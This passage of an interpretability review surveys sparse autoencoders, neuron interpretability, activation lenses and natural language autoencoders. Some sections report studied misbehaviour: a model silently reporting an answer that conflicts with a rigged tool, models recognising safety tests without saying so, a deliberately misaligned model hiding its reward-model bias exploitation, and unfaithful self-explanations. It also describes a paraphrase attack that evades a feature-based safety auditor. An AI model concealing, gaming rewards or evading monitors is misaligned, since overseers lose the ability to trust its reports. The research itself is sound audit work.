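For example, a model might complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Suppose a Texas feature has a strength of 4, and d_s·w_t is 0.5 for a later feature that promotes "Austin". The Texas feature then contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the later feature's input. If a feature for capital cities contributes 1 and the error terms another 1, these two features account for three quarters of the input. The remaining quarter comes from unlabeled parts of the MLPs' output that the transcoders failed to capture.

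The graph also doesn't explain why the heads attended where they did, because the method takes the attention weights as given. Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to a version of Claude in 2025 and reported that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are mostly successes, so they aren't typical of the method's results.

The features and arrows in an attribution graph belong to the substitute network. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that the same is true of many well-known interpretations of language models. They use the term "interpretable replacement network" for both sparse autoencoders and transcoders. Error terms make the substitute's output correct for one prompt, but they are just the differences from the original model recorded on that prompt, so researchers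 have to calculate new ones for the next. Ladner and Althoff argue that correcting the substitute separately for each input partly defeats the purpose of finding a mechanism the model uses in general.

Without error terms, the substitute can be much worse than the original. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that replacing one layer's hidden states with an autoencoder's reconstructions usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Replacing several layers at once could be worse still. Neel Nanda replied that this seemed right, but that it is hard to convert a loss in accuracy into computing power reliably. Bushnaq was describing the best autoencoders of 2024, and later ones may do better.

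Researchers can test a feature on the original model because the feature is also a direction in that model's hidden states. Tiwari and colleagues did this by subtracting features from Gemma's hidden states and counting how many answers changed. Such a test can show that the direction affects the original model's output, but not whether the model uses the direction as a single unit or whether it is just useful to the autoencoder for rebuilding hidden states.

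### Features that split and merge

The number of features in an autoencoder affects what the features mean. Suppose we give the autoencoder for music, cooking and law a fourth feature with direction d₄ = (0.5, 0.87), and change the encoder to

f_i = ReLU(2d_i·h − 1)

The larger autoencoder now rebuilds the hidden state for "music and cooking" perfectly, using only the new feature at strength 1. The loss for that text falls from 0.35 to 0.1 and the other texts are unaffected, so this autoencoder is better by that measure. But the invented model has no separate feature for the combination, and the autoencoder's "music" feature is now inactive on a text that is partly about music.

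Real autoencoders can develop similar gaps. Barez and colleagues list feature absorption among the failure modes of sparse autoencoders. In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover. For instance, a "plural noun" feature might not activate on "dogs" because a "dogs" feature already includes the plural. Someone who read only the texts that activate the "plural noun" feature would not notice the exception, and might conclude that the model had failed to recognise "dogs" as plural.

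Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether a large enough autoencoder would find a definitive list of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and made up of features that cannot be divided further. An earlier result from Bricken and colleagues gave reason for doubt. They had found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, which split in a larger autoencoder into three features, for letters, digits and encoded text.

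Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and moved features from larger ones into smaller ones. Some of the added features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoder had been missing information. Others made it worse because the smaller autoencoder already had similar features, so the reconstruction included the same information twice. A cosine similarity of about 0.7 to the nearest existing feature roughly separated the two groups.

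Some features in the larger autoencoders each resembled several features in a smaller one, which suggests that they were combinations of those features. The penalty on feature strength encourages such combinations. Suppose a model represents "blue" and "square" as two directions of length 1 at right angles. Rebuilding a blue square from separate features requires a strength of 1 for each, or 2 in total. A single "blue square" feature along the diagonal needs a strength of only √2, or about 1.41. With three colours and three shapes, a small autoencoder might learn six separate features, while a large one learns all nine combinations and has a smaller penalty.

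Leask and colleagues looked for combinations in GPT-2 by training another sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. The second autoencoder split a feature for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", and many of the parts resembled features from smaller autoencoders. Larger autoencoders therefore capture more information but don't necessarily get closer to basic units. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the size that suits the task. That is sensible for building a useful tool, but the feature list then partly reflects the researcher's choice of size.

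### Features that change with the random seed

An autoencoder starts training from random weights, and training it again with a different random seed can give different features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same hidden states from GPT-2. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features and used 64 at a time. They counted a feature as reappearing in another autoencoder if that autoencoder had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7.

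A feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders on average, but many features reappeared almost every time and a smaller group almost never did. The researchers called a feature stable if it reappeared at least 95% of the time and unstable if it reappeared at most 5% of the time.

Removing stable features from the reconstruction given to GPT-2 worsened its predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Labels for stable features more often described phrases or broader meanings, and 11% of them contained the word "substring", compared with 39% of the labels for unstable features. GPT-5 was 88% accurate at telling from the label alone whether a feature was stable.

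Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable features are not just noise, because although individual ones rarely reappeared, as a group they covered much the same part of the space each time. If a model uses a flat plane within its hidden states, one autoencoder might describe positions in it with horizontal and vertical axes, and another with two diagonal ones. Both descriptions work, and we can't tell from the hidden states alone which axes are right. This is the problem of identifiability again. When the researchers planted known features in artificial data, the autoencoders likewise found the right region but not the individual features. However, the region shared by the unstable features was large. By one measure it took up about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable features, so knowing the region narrows down an unstable feature only a little.

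Using only stable features would avoid part of the problem. Gerasimov and colleagues collected features from several autoencoders and built new autoencoders from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, these rebuilt hidden states almost as well as ordinary autoencoders. But a feature can reappear because all the autoencoders share a bias, such as the one towards "blue square", so stability doesn't prove that a feature is a unit of the model. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which examines how stability depends on the amount of training data, concludes that an autoencoder's functional behaviour, such as how well it rebuilds hidden states, doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

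### Readable features from random transformers

Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and had a language model label the features. A label's score measures how well a language model can predict from the label when the feature will be active. Ladner and Althoff report that the scores were similar for random and trained transformers.

A random transformer still computes different hidden states for "dog" and "court", so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active on "court", and a language model can label it correctly. The label is misleading only if someone takes it as evidence of what the transformer has learned. Label scores as similar as these would probably fail the comparison with random networks that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes.

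A high score for a label is still some evidence that an autoencoder trained with another seed would find the feature again, though this is a weaker claim than saying the model uses the feature. In the GPT-2 experiments, 4.5 times as many stable features as unstable ones had perfect scores.

### The same sentence in other words

If a feature describes how a model processes the meaning of a sentence, it should usually stay active when someone rephrases the sentence. Ladner and Althoff tested this on autoencoders and transcoders for five open models. For minor paraphrases, they replaced one content word with a synonym from a dictionary database, and for medium ones, all the content words before the target word. For major ones, a language model rewrote the sentence but kept the target word.

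They compared the 20 strongest features before and after the change, using the Jaccard index:

J = features in both lists / features in either list

If the lists share 10 features, J is 10/30, or 0.33. The table gives the average across layers.

| Model | Substitute | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
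| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

After a minor paraphrase, an index of 0.37 means that about 11 of the 20 features were still on the list, and 0.78 means that 17 or 18 were. Ladner and Althoff emphasise drops of 73% and 95%, but those figures come from the worst layer of the worst case, GPT-2's autoencoder. However, all the figures are upper limits on how well the features would survive an attack, because an attacker could find a paraphrase that changes more of them.

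To illustrate the danger, they describe a safety auditor who reads the active features and refuses requests about growing a pathogen. After a request is reworded slightly, the strongest features describe workplace culture instead of bacterial cultures, and the auditor lets the request through.

The features might have changed because the underlying model processed the paraphrase differently, in which case a faithful substitute *should* show different features. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge this and report that the model changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the minor paraphrases. Synonyms from a dictionary often don't fit the context, so some of these changes may have been correct.

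The model's sensitivity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. On minor paraphrases, GPT-2's autoencoder scored 0.37 and its transcoder scored 0.79, although both describe the same model. The comparison is imperfect because the autoencoder rebuilds the residual stream, while the transcoder imitates an MLP. It would help to know how much GPT-2's hidden states changed, and how many features remained when its prediction stayed the same.

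Ladner and Althoff also measured how closely the substitutes match the model, using software that can prove an upper limit on the difference between two networks for every input in a region around a sentence. The gap was large throughout GPT-2 and grew in later layers. Retraining the layer 6 autoencoder to reduce this limit lowered it by about 90%. Yet they could only prove that two or three of the top 20 features would survive every change in the region. They attribute this to the model, since the new autoencoder matches it much more closely. If they are right, a list of active features can accurately describe one run but be of little use for predicting how the model would handle a slightly different sentence.

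### The 2026 return to neurons

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that neurons are readable after all. If so, researchers could study the model directly and would not need a substitute. Cammarata reconsiders InceptionV1, an image network in which he and others had found some of the best-known polysemantic neurons. One neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that both have in common.

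Another example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. In 2020, Cammarata and Chris Olah took this to mean that the network was storing "car" in a combination of neurons for later layers to use. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses this combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit like it.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. The original's last layer had almost no interpretable neurons, but in the new version 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks used superposition when they ran out of neurons, the smaller ones should have packed more unrelated things into each neuron. He found that their neurons covered broader categories instead. A small network might have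 one neuron for all cars, while a larger one might have separate neurons for different kinds.

The experiment with different sizes is the most persuasive part of the argument, because the two explanations predict different results. But it covers only one family of image networks, and the essay's evidence on language models is much weaker. In a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function and another 7% have two related ones. Neurons in this model can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign as a pole. He warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one thing.

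Whether a neuron is polysemantic depends on what counts as one feature. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalisation and regards it as much less worrying than an arbitrary mixture, since each step is a sensible extension of the last. Someone who saw only the final neuron's top texts might still call it polysemantic. The neuron's history explains why it responds to both the letters and the phrase, but a researcher reading a single run still has to work out which of them activated it.

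According to the news report, Christopher Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thought people could explain less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

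### Evidence from language models

In November, Goodfire published more detailed evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP consists of many smaller ones, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using these descriptions, another model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but say that most have either one role or one that matters far more than the rest.

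The experiment left out an expert that is active for every token. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, found that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule once this expert is included. The post also compares how many neurons 23 models each need per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has many more neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

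Each neuron can have a clear meaning even when many are active, but a complete explanation of a single word is impractical to read when it involves 286,000 labelled neurons. Sparse autoencoders are attractive partly because they describe a hidden state with a few dozen features. However, far fewer than 286,000 neurons may be enough to explain a particular behaviour. The agreement circuit that Yao and colleagues found in Pythia-1b contains 18 neurons and one attention head.

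The router may also make neurons look more specialised than they are. If it sends mainly legal text to one expert, a neuron there can respond to legal text only because that neuron receives little else. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens by similarity without using the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. No one has yet run that check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends less on the token.

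testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that the results depend on the texts used. The post recommends testing the descriptions on unfamiliar material, such as nonsense, patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, and attempts to get around its safety training. People most want an explanation when a model behaves unexpectedly, and a description that works on ordinary text may fail there. Telling a matching passage from a random one is also a fairly easy test, because a vague description of the topic could be enough.

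### One output for unrelated inputs

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published on Anthropic's alignment blog in November, examines what polysemantic neurons add to the residual stream, whereas most research on these neurons examines what activates them. A neuron with activation a adds aw, where w is its column in the MLP's second matrix. Because w is fixed, whatever activates the neuron can change only how far it moves the hidden state along one line.

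In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron in layer 28 promotes the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description based on the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention "John". The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but its output has a single clear effect.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. In a companion post, they report that neurons can steer a model about as well as trained methods.

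The 1% figure concerns what a neuron adds in a particular case, so it does not show that 99% of neurons have a single meaning. The "John" neuron, for example, passes even though it responds to both a computer program and a biblical author. Explaining *why* the neuron was active still requires separating the two. Whether an output counts as one concept also depends on how researchers translate the vector w into words, because a translation that shows only the strongest effect could miss a weaker, unrelated one.

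Superposition could occur in the residual stream even if MLP neurons are mostly free of it. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects this pattern in well-trained models that are close to their full capacity. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. In Pythia-1b, for example, the 16 layers have 131,072 neurons in total, and each neuron adds its own vector to a residual stream of only 2,048 dimensions. With 64 neurons per dimension, these vectors can't all be at right angles to each other. Many may be similar or rarely active together, and the count alone doesn't prove superposition. But readable neurons would not by themselves make the hidden states between layers readable, because each hidden state adds together the outputs of many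 neurons and attention heads.

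## Translating hidden states into words

Some methods translate a whole hidden state into words instead of splitting it into neurons or features. The translation is easier to read than a list of features, but its words may come from the model's computation, the prompt or information already stored in the translator.

### Two lenses

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes a transformer's final step, the comparison with one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and applies it to a hidden state from an earlier layer:

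logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here h is the hidden state, the rows of W_U are the vocabulary vectors, and norm is the rescaling step before the final scores. The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. This works fairly well near the end of the network, where the remaining layers add little. In early layers, the highest-scoring words are often meaningless, because later layers still have to convert the information into a form that affects the output.

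Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, account for that conversion with a "Jacobian lens". For each layer, these Anthropic researchers measured how a small change to one token's hidden state changes the final hidden states of that token and all later ones. These rates of change form a matrix, the Jacobian. They averaged it over many positions in 1,000 texts to get one matrix J for each layer:

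Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

Suppose a model has hidden states of two numbers. Its score for "Paris" is the second number of the final hidden state, and its score for "Rome" is the negative of that number. In half of all contexts, the remaining layers add three times the first number to the second, and in the other half they add the first number only once. At an earlier layer, the hidden state is (1, 0). If we ignore the rescaling, the logit lens gives both cities a score of 0. The Jacobian lens uses the average effect, which is to add twice the first number to the second, so J h is (1, 2) and the scores are 2 and −2. If these are the only two words in the vocabulary, "Paris" gets a probability of 98%.

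Because of the averaging, the lens lists words that a hidden state tends to make the model produce at some point, whatever the context. The model may not be about to write any of them.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. When it read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each word's direction in the hidden state is its row of W_U J. When the researchers swapped the hidden state's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

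On 50 two-step questions like this, the expected new answer ranked first after the swap 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to find the number. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction might have contained some of the direction for "8", so that the swap replaced the answer directly.

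Gurnee and colleagues define the "J-space" as what a few of these word directions can express together. It accounted for at most about 10% of the variance in the hidden states. To test whether this small part matters most, they found a direction for each unspoken intermediate concept by averaging hidden states from prompts that implied it, without using the lens. They split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, then repeated the swaps on 90 questions.

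| Part swapped | Answers that changed as expected |
|---|---|
| Inside the J-space (roughly 10% to 15% of the direction's variance) | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space components held at their original values | 6% |

As with grammatical number in the earlier invented model, a small share of the variance had most of the effect on the answer.

The researchers compare the J-space to the "global workspace" proposed in neuroscience, where a few pieces of information become available to many brain processes at once. If the comparison holds, a single swap should change the model's answers to many kinds of question. Replacing "France" with "China" did change its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Over 16 types of question, 76 of 192 swaps put the expected answer first, and 101 did so at double strength. Several different operations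 therefore seem to use the same direction as input, but nearly half the swaps failed even at double strength. Number words failed most often. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

Another experiment shows how someone could misread the lens. While the model read a passage in Spanish, the researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" in its hidden states with the one for "French". When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The lens had shown "Spanish" in both cases, so a reader could not tell from the word alone whether the model was using that direction for the task.

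In the other experiment, the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width. It broke the lines at about the right place, which requires some record of their length. But numbers appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked how long a line was. A word's absence from the lens is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

The lens also covers only concepts that a single token can name. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, used it on two open models planning moves through a grid, to predict which of four moves each model would choose if it had to answer immediately. The lens was right 27% of the time for one model and 33% for the other, compared with 25% by chance. Linear probes reached 80% and 50% at tokens where the lens gave direction words a high total probability, and did worse at random tokens. In these models, the lens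 could help researchers decide where to use a probe but could not replace one.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* accepts that the J-space is a significant finding and that the workspace hypothesis led to useful predictions, but warns that it is easy to read too much into analysis done after the fact. The swaps deserve more weight than the comparison with the brain, because their results don't depend on what the researchers called the directions.

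### Describing a hidden state in sentences

A list of words leaves the reader to guess how they fit together. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that produces whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model they want to explain:

1. They run the original model on a text and save one token's hidden state, h.
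2. They insert h into the first copy, the "verbaliser", where a token's embedding would normally go. A fixed prompt asks for a description, and the verbaliser writes four or five short passages.
3. They give only this description to the second copy, the "reconstructor", which has just the layers up to the one that produced h. A learned linear map, plus a constant, turns its last hidden state into an estimate ĥ.
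4. They compute the error ‖h − ĥ‖² and adjust the reconstructor to reduce it. Through reinforcement learning, the verbaliser becomes more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors.

The original model doesn't change. The design resembles a sparse autoencoder's, with English text in place of the list of feature strengths.

The loss doesn't require the description to be readable, and in some early runs the text turned to gibberish while the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbaliser close to the style of these summaries. Reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the hidden states after training on the summaries, and 60% to 80% by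 the end of the main training.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions in five settings where they knew what the hidden state should contain. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models they studied, though some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% for Opus 4.6 on one classification test. The researchers point out that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all these tests, so the tests are useful mainly for comparing versions of the method.

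### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the method to investigate why early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one conversation, Russian appeared in the descriptions well before the user mentioned vodka, as if the model had classed the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect a fault in the training data, where they found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language.

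In another case, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

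They also looked for signs that the model recognised safety tests without saying so. They generated descriptions for 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. This method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. It flagged only two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. The flagging rate generally fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. It also rose when they steered the model towards the idea of a test and fell when they steered it away.

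These results show that the descriptions track something that differs between tests and ordinary use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that the results don't show that the model *believes* it is being tested. A hidden state that recorded only artificial wording or the format of a benchmark would respond to all these changes in the same way as a belief would.

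Another experiment used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training texts included documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model then learned to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting known biases.

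Agents that could read the descriptions sometimes succeeded without seeing any of the model's training data, which the researchers had not reliably achieved with earlier tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The descriptions did not significantly increase the number of individual biases the agents found, though. The layer also mattered, because descriptions from a layer two thirds of the way through the model never mentioned reward models.

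### Good reconstructions from false sentences

The descriptions often contain false statements about the text. One description of a passage about Korea's Joseon dynasty named a historical source that the passage did not include. A small invented example shows how such mistakes can persist despite training.

Suppose each hidden state consists of two numbers. The first is 10 for texts about Korean history and −10 for texts about French history. The second is 1 if the text mentions a king and −1 if it does not, and half the texts on each country mention one. The verbaliser always identifies the right country but adds "mentions a king" to every description. The reconstructor's best estimates are then (10, 0) and (−10, 0), so the squared error is always 1. The total variance is 100 + 1 = 101, and the reconstruction explains 1 − 1/101, or 99%, of it, even though half the statements about kings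 are false. Removing every statement about kings would not change this score, so training the verbaliser to raise the score would not discourage them.

The verbaliser could even call every Korean text French and every French text Korean. A reconstructor trained with it would learn to reverse the labels, and the score would still be 99%. The initial summaries make such a code unlikely, but the loss does not rule it out. Šekrst and Geld conclude that a description that allows good reconstruction identifies the hidden state but may still be wrong about what the state does.

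The reconstruction error does give some information about whether a description's claims are true. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, removing a true claim raised the error more on average than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to check individual claims. Statements about a text's general theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

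Those checks work only for claims about the text. To test a claim about the model's plans, the researchers used a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The descriptions at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, rebuilt a hidden state from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's real hidden state. When they added it strongly enough, the couplet ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Replacing the real hidden state with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no such effect in Opus 4.6. The edit therefore captured something the model could use, but the full description could not replace the hidden state.

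Longer training can make descriptions less useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained verbalisers for the open model Qwen3-8B. As training continued, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing the technique behind a maths answer or the period of an old book. For a final 50 steps, the researchers also rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones, which made the descriptions substantially more accurate. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague.

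In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) change the reconstruction task. When the reconstructor has to give a single best estimate, two descriptions can earn the same reward even if they are compatible with different ranges of hidden states. Their method models the whole range. In three model families, it kept the gains in usefulness and limited the growth of false claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) evaluates each claim separately, so a false sentence doesn't get credit for the true ones around it.

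### Explainers trained on questions

Another approach is to train a model to answer questions about hidden states. Pan and colleagues tell a model to behave in a certain way, such as bringing up quantum mechanics, and save its hidden states from the conversation that follows. Because they know the instruction, they can write questions with known answers and train a second model to answer them from the hidden states.

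When an explainer takes questions, users can ask about what interests them, but the question may suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained such explainers and found that rewording a question could shift the explainers' scores by 10%. When asked about a prompt on bypassing electronic locks, one explainer made up a story about memorable brand names. A natural language autoencoder also makes things up, but it receives no question that could suggest an answer.

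*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Belinda Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can explain itself better than another model can explain it. The survey by Barez and colleagues lists this "privileged access hypothesis" among the field's core hypotheses. Li, Guo and colleagues trained several explainers for Llama-3.1-8B on three kinds of question: which texts activate a direction, what happens when researchers patch a hidden state, and how the model's answer changes when part of the prompt is missing. Existing interpretability methods supplied the correct answers.

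The table gives results for the first kind of question. The middle column gives a score out of 100 for how closely the explainer's description matched a feature's existing label. The last column shows how well another model could use the description of a whole hidden state to predict where similar activity would occur, measured as a correlation multiplied by 100.

| Explainer | Features | Whole hidden states |
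|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the model being explained | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, after practice at converting the smaller model's hidden states | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

Llama-3.1-8B was better at explaining itself than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B was at explaining it, especially on whole hidden states, which were not in the training data. But the 8B model's predecessor explained it just as well, and the 70B model improved greatly once it learned to convert the 8B model's hidden states into its own format. The advantage therefore seems to come from having similar hidden states, which is a weaker kind of privileged access than self-knowledge. The explainers are also trained on other methods' answers, so they learn any misleading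 feature labels those answers contain.

### Was the answer already in the prompt?

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether descriptions of hidden states contain anything the input text did not already reveal. It studied two methods: Patchscopes, which inserts a hidden state into a prompt for an ordinary model, and LIT, developed by Pan and colleagues, which trains the model that reads the hidden states. On questions such as which currency a country uses, Patchscopes was right 38% of the time with Llama, and LIT was right 64% of the time. The same Llama model also scored 64% when it saw only the original text. Results on these questions therefore can't show that either method reads anything from the hidden state beyond what the original text reveals.

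To separate the two sources, the researchers invented people and trained the target model, but not the model that read its hidden states, on their biographies. When the facts fitted stereotypes about the names, LIT identified the person's country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts, its accuracy fell to 3%. With entirely made-up names and answers, both methods scored zero on every question, although the target model had learned the facts.

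They also tried the reverse, teaching the facts only to the model that read the hidden states. A faithful translation of the target's hidden states should have scored zero, because the target had not been trained on any facts about these people. But LIT was right 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question, and Patchscopes 24% to 50%. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses from a short list of options, but only the model that read the hidden states had been trained on that list.

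This matters for the audit of the misaligned Haiku model. Its verbaliser started as a copy of that model, so it had also learned about the fictional Oxford study. A hidden state that contained only "chocolate in a recipe" might have been enough to make the verbaliser mention the study. It is still useful for an auditor to find that the knowledge was somewhere in the model's weights, but the result is weaker evidence that the model was representing the study when it wrote the recipe.

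Bazzani and Mossing found some evidence that descriptions can add information. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of an essay's author, a blogger's age group and the period of a book. Under almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately with descriptions of its hidden states than with the text. The text did contain the information, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone. The descriptions revealed something that Qwen3-8B could not report when asked, which is useful for an audit. A classifier trained on the text would be a harder comparison.

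Karvonen and colleagues tested how well different methods predict whether a change to the prompt will alter a model's behaviour. Several methods based on hidden states, including natural language autoencoders, did no better than a reader who saw only the transcript.

### How Claude says it adds

The simplest way to get an explanation in words is to ask the model. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 with an attribution graph of the calculation. The model said that it got 95 by adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

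The graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the answer at about 92. The other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. Together they gave 95. The graph contained no step in which the model carried a 1.

The two accounts predict different results for an intervention. Suppose a researcher makes the final-digit path behave as if the second number ended in 0, so that it computes 6 + 0 = 6. If the model used the school method, it would have nothing to carry and would answer 86. If it combined the two paths, it should answer 96, the number ending in 6 that is closest to 92.

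Claude's account is highly plausible because people explain addition this way, and Claude was trained on many such explanations. It learned to do addition separately, from examples where only the correct result mattered, so its explanation need not match its method. The graph is also imperfect because it describes a substitute network, but its disagreement with Claude's account is still good evidence that a model's account of its method can be unfaithful even when its answer is right.

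When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the Jacobian lens showed 21, 42 and 49 reaching the top of its ranking in that order across the layers. These are the results of the three steps, but the lens alone could not show how the model added 4 and 17.

### Tests of introspection

Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, from October 2025, presents evidence that models can report their internal states. Jack Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought", and in some trials added the direction for a concept to their hidden states. The models sometimes detected the injection and rarely reported one that had not happened.

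*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. A model's report must depend on its internal states in a way that the input alone can't explain, and it must come from a representation *about* those states. The second condition is harder to test. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state exceeds a certain length could detect injections reliably without representing its own states as such.

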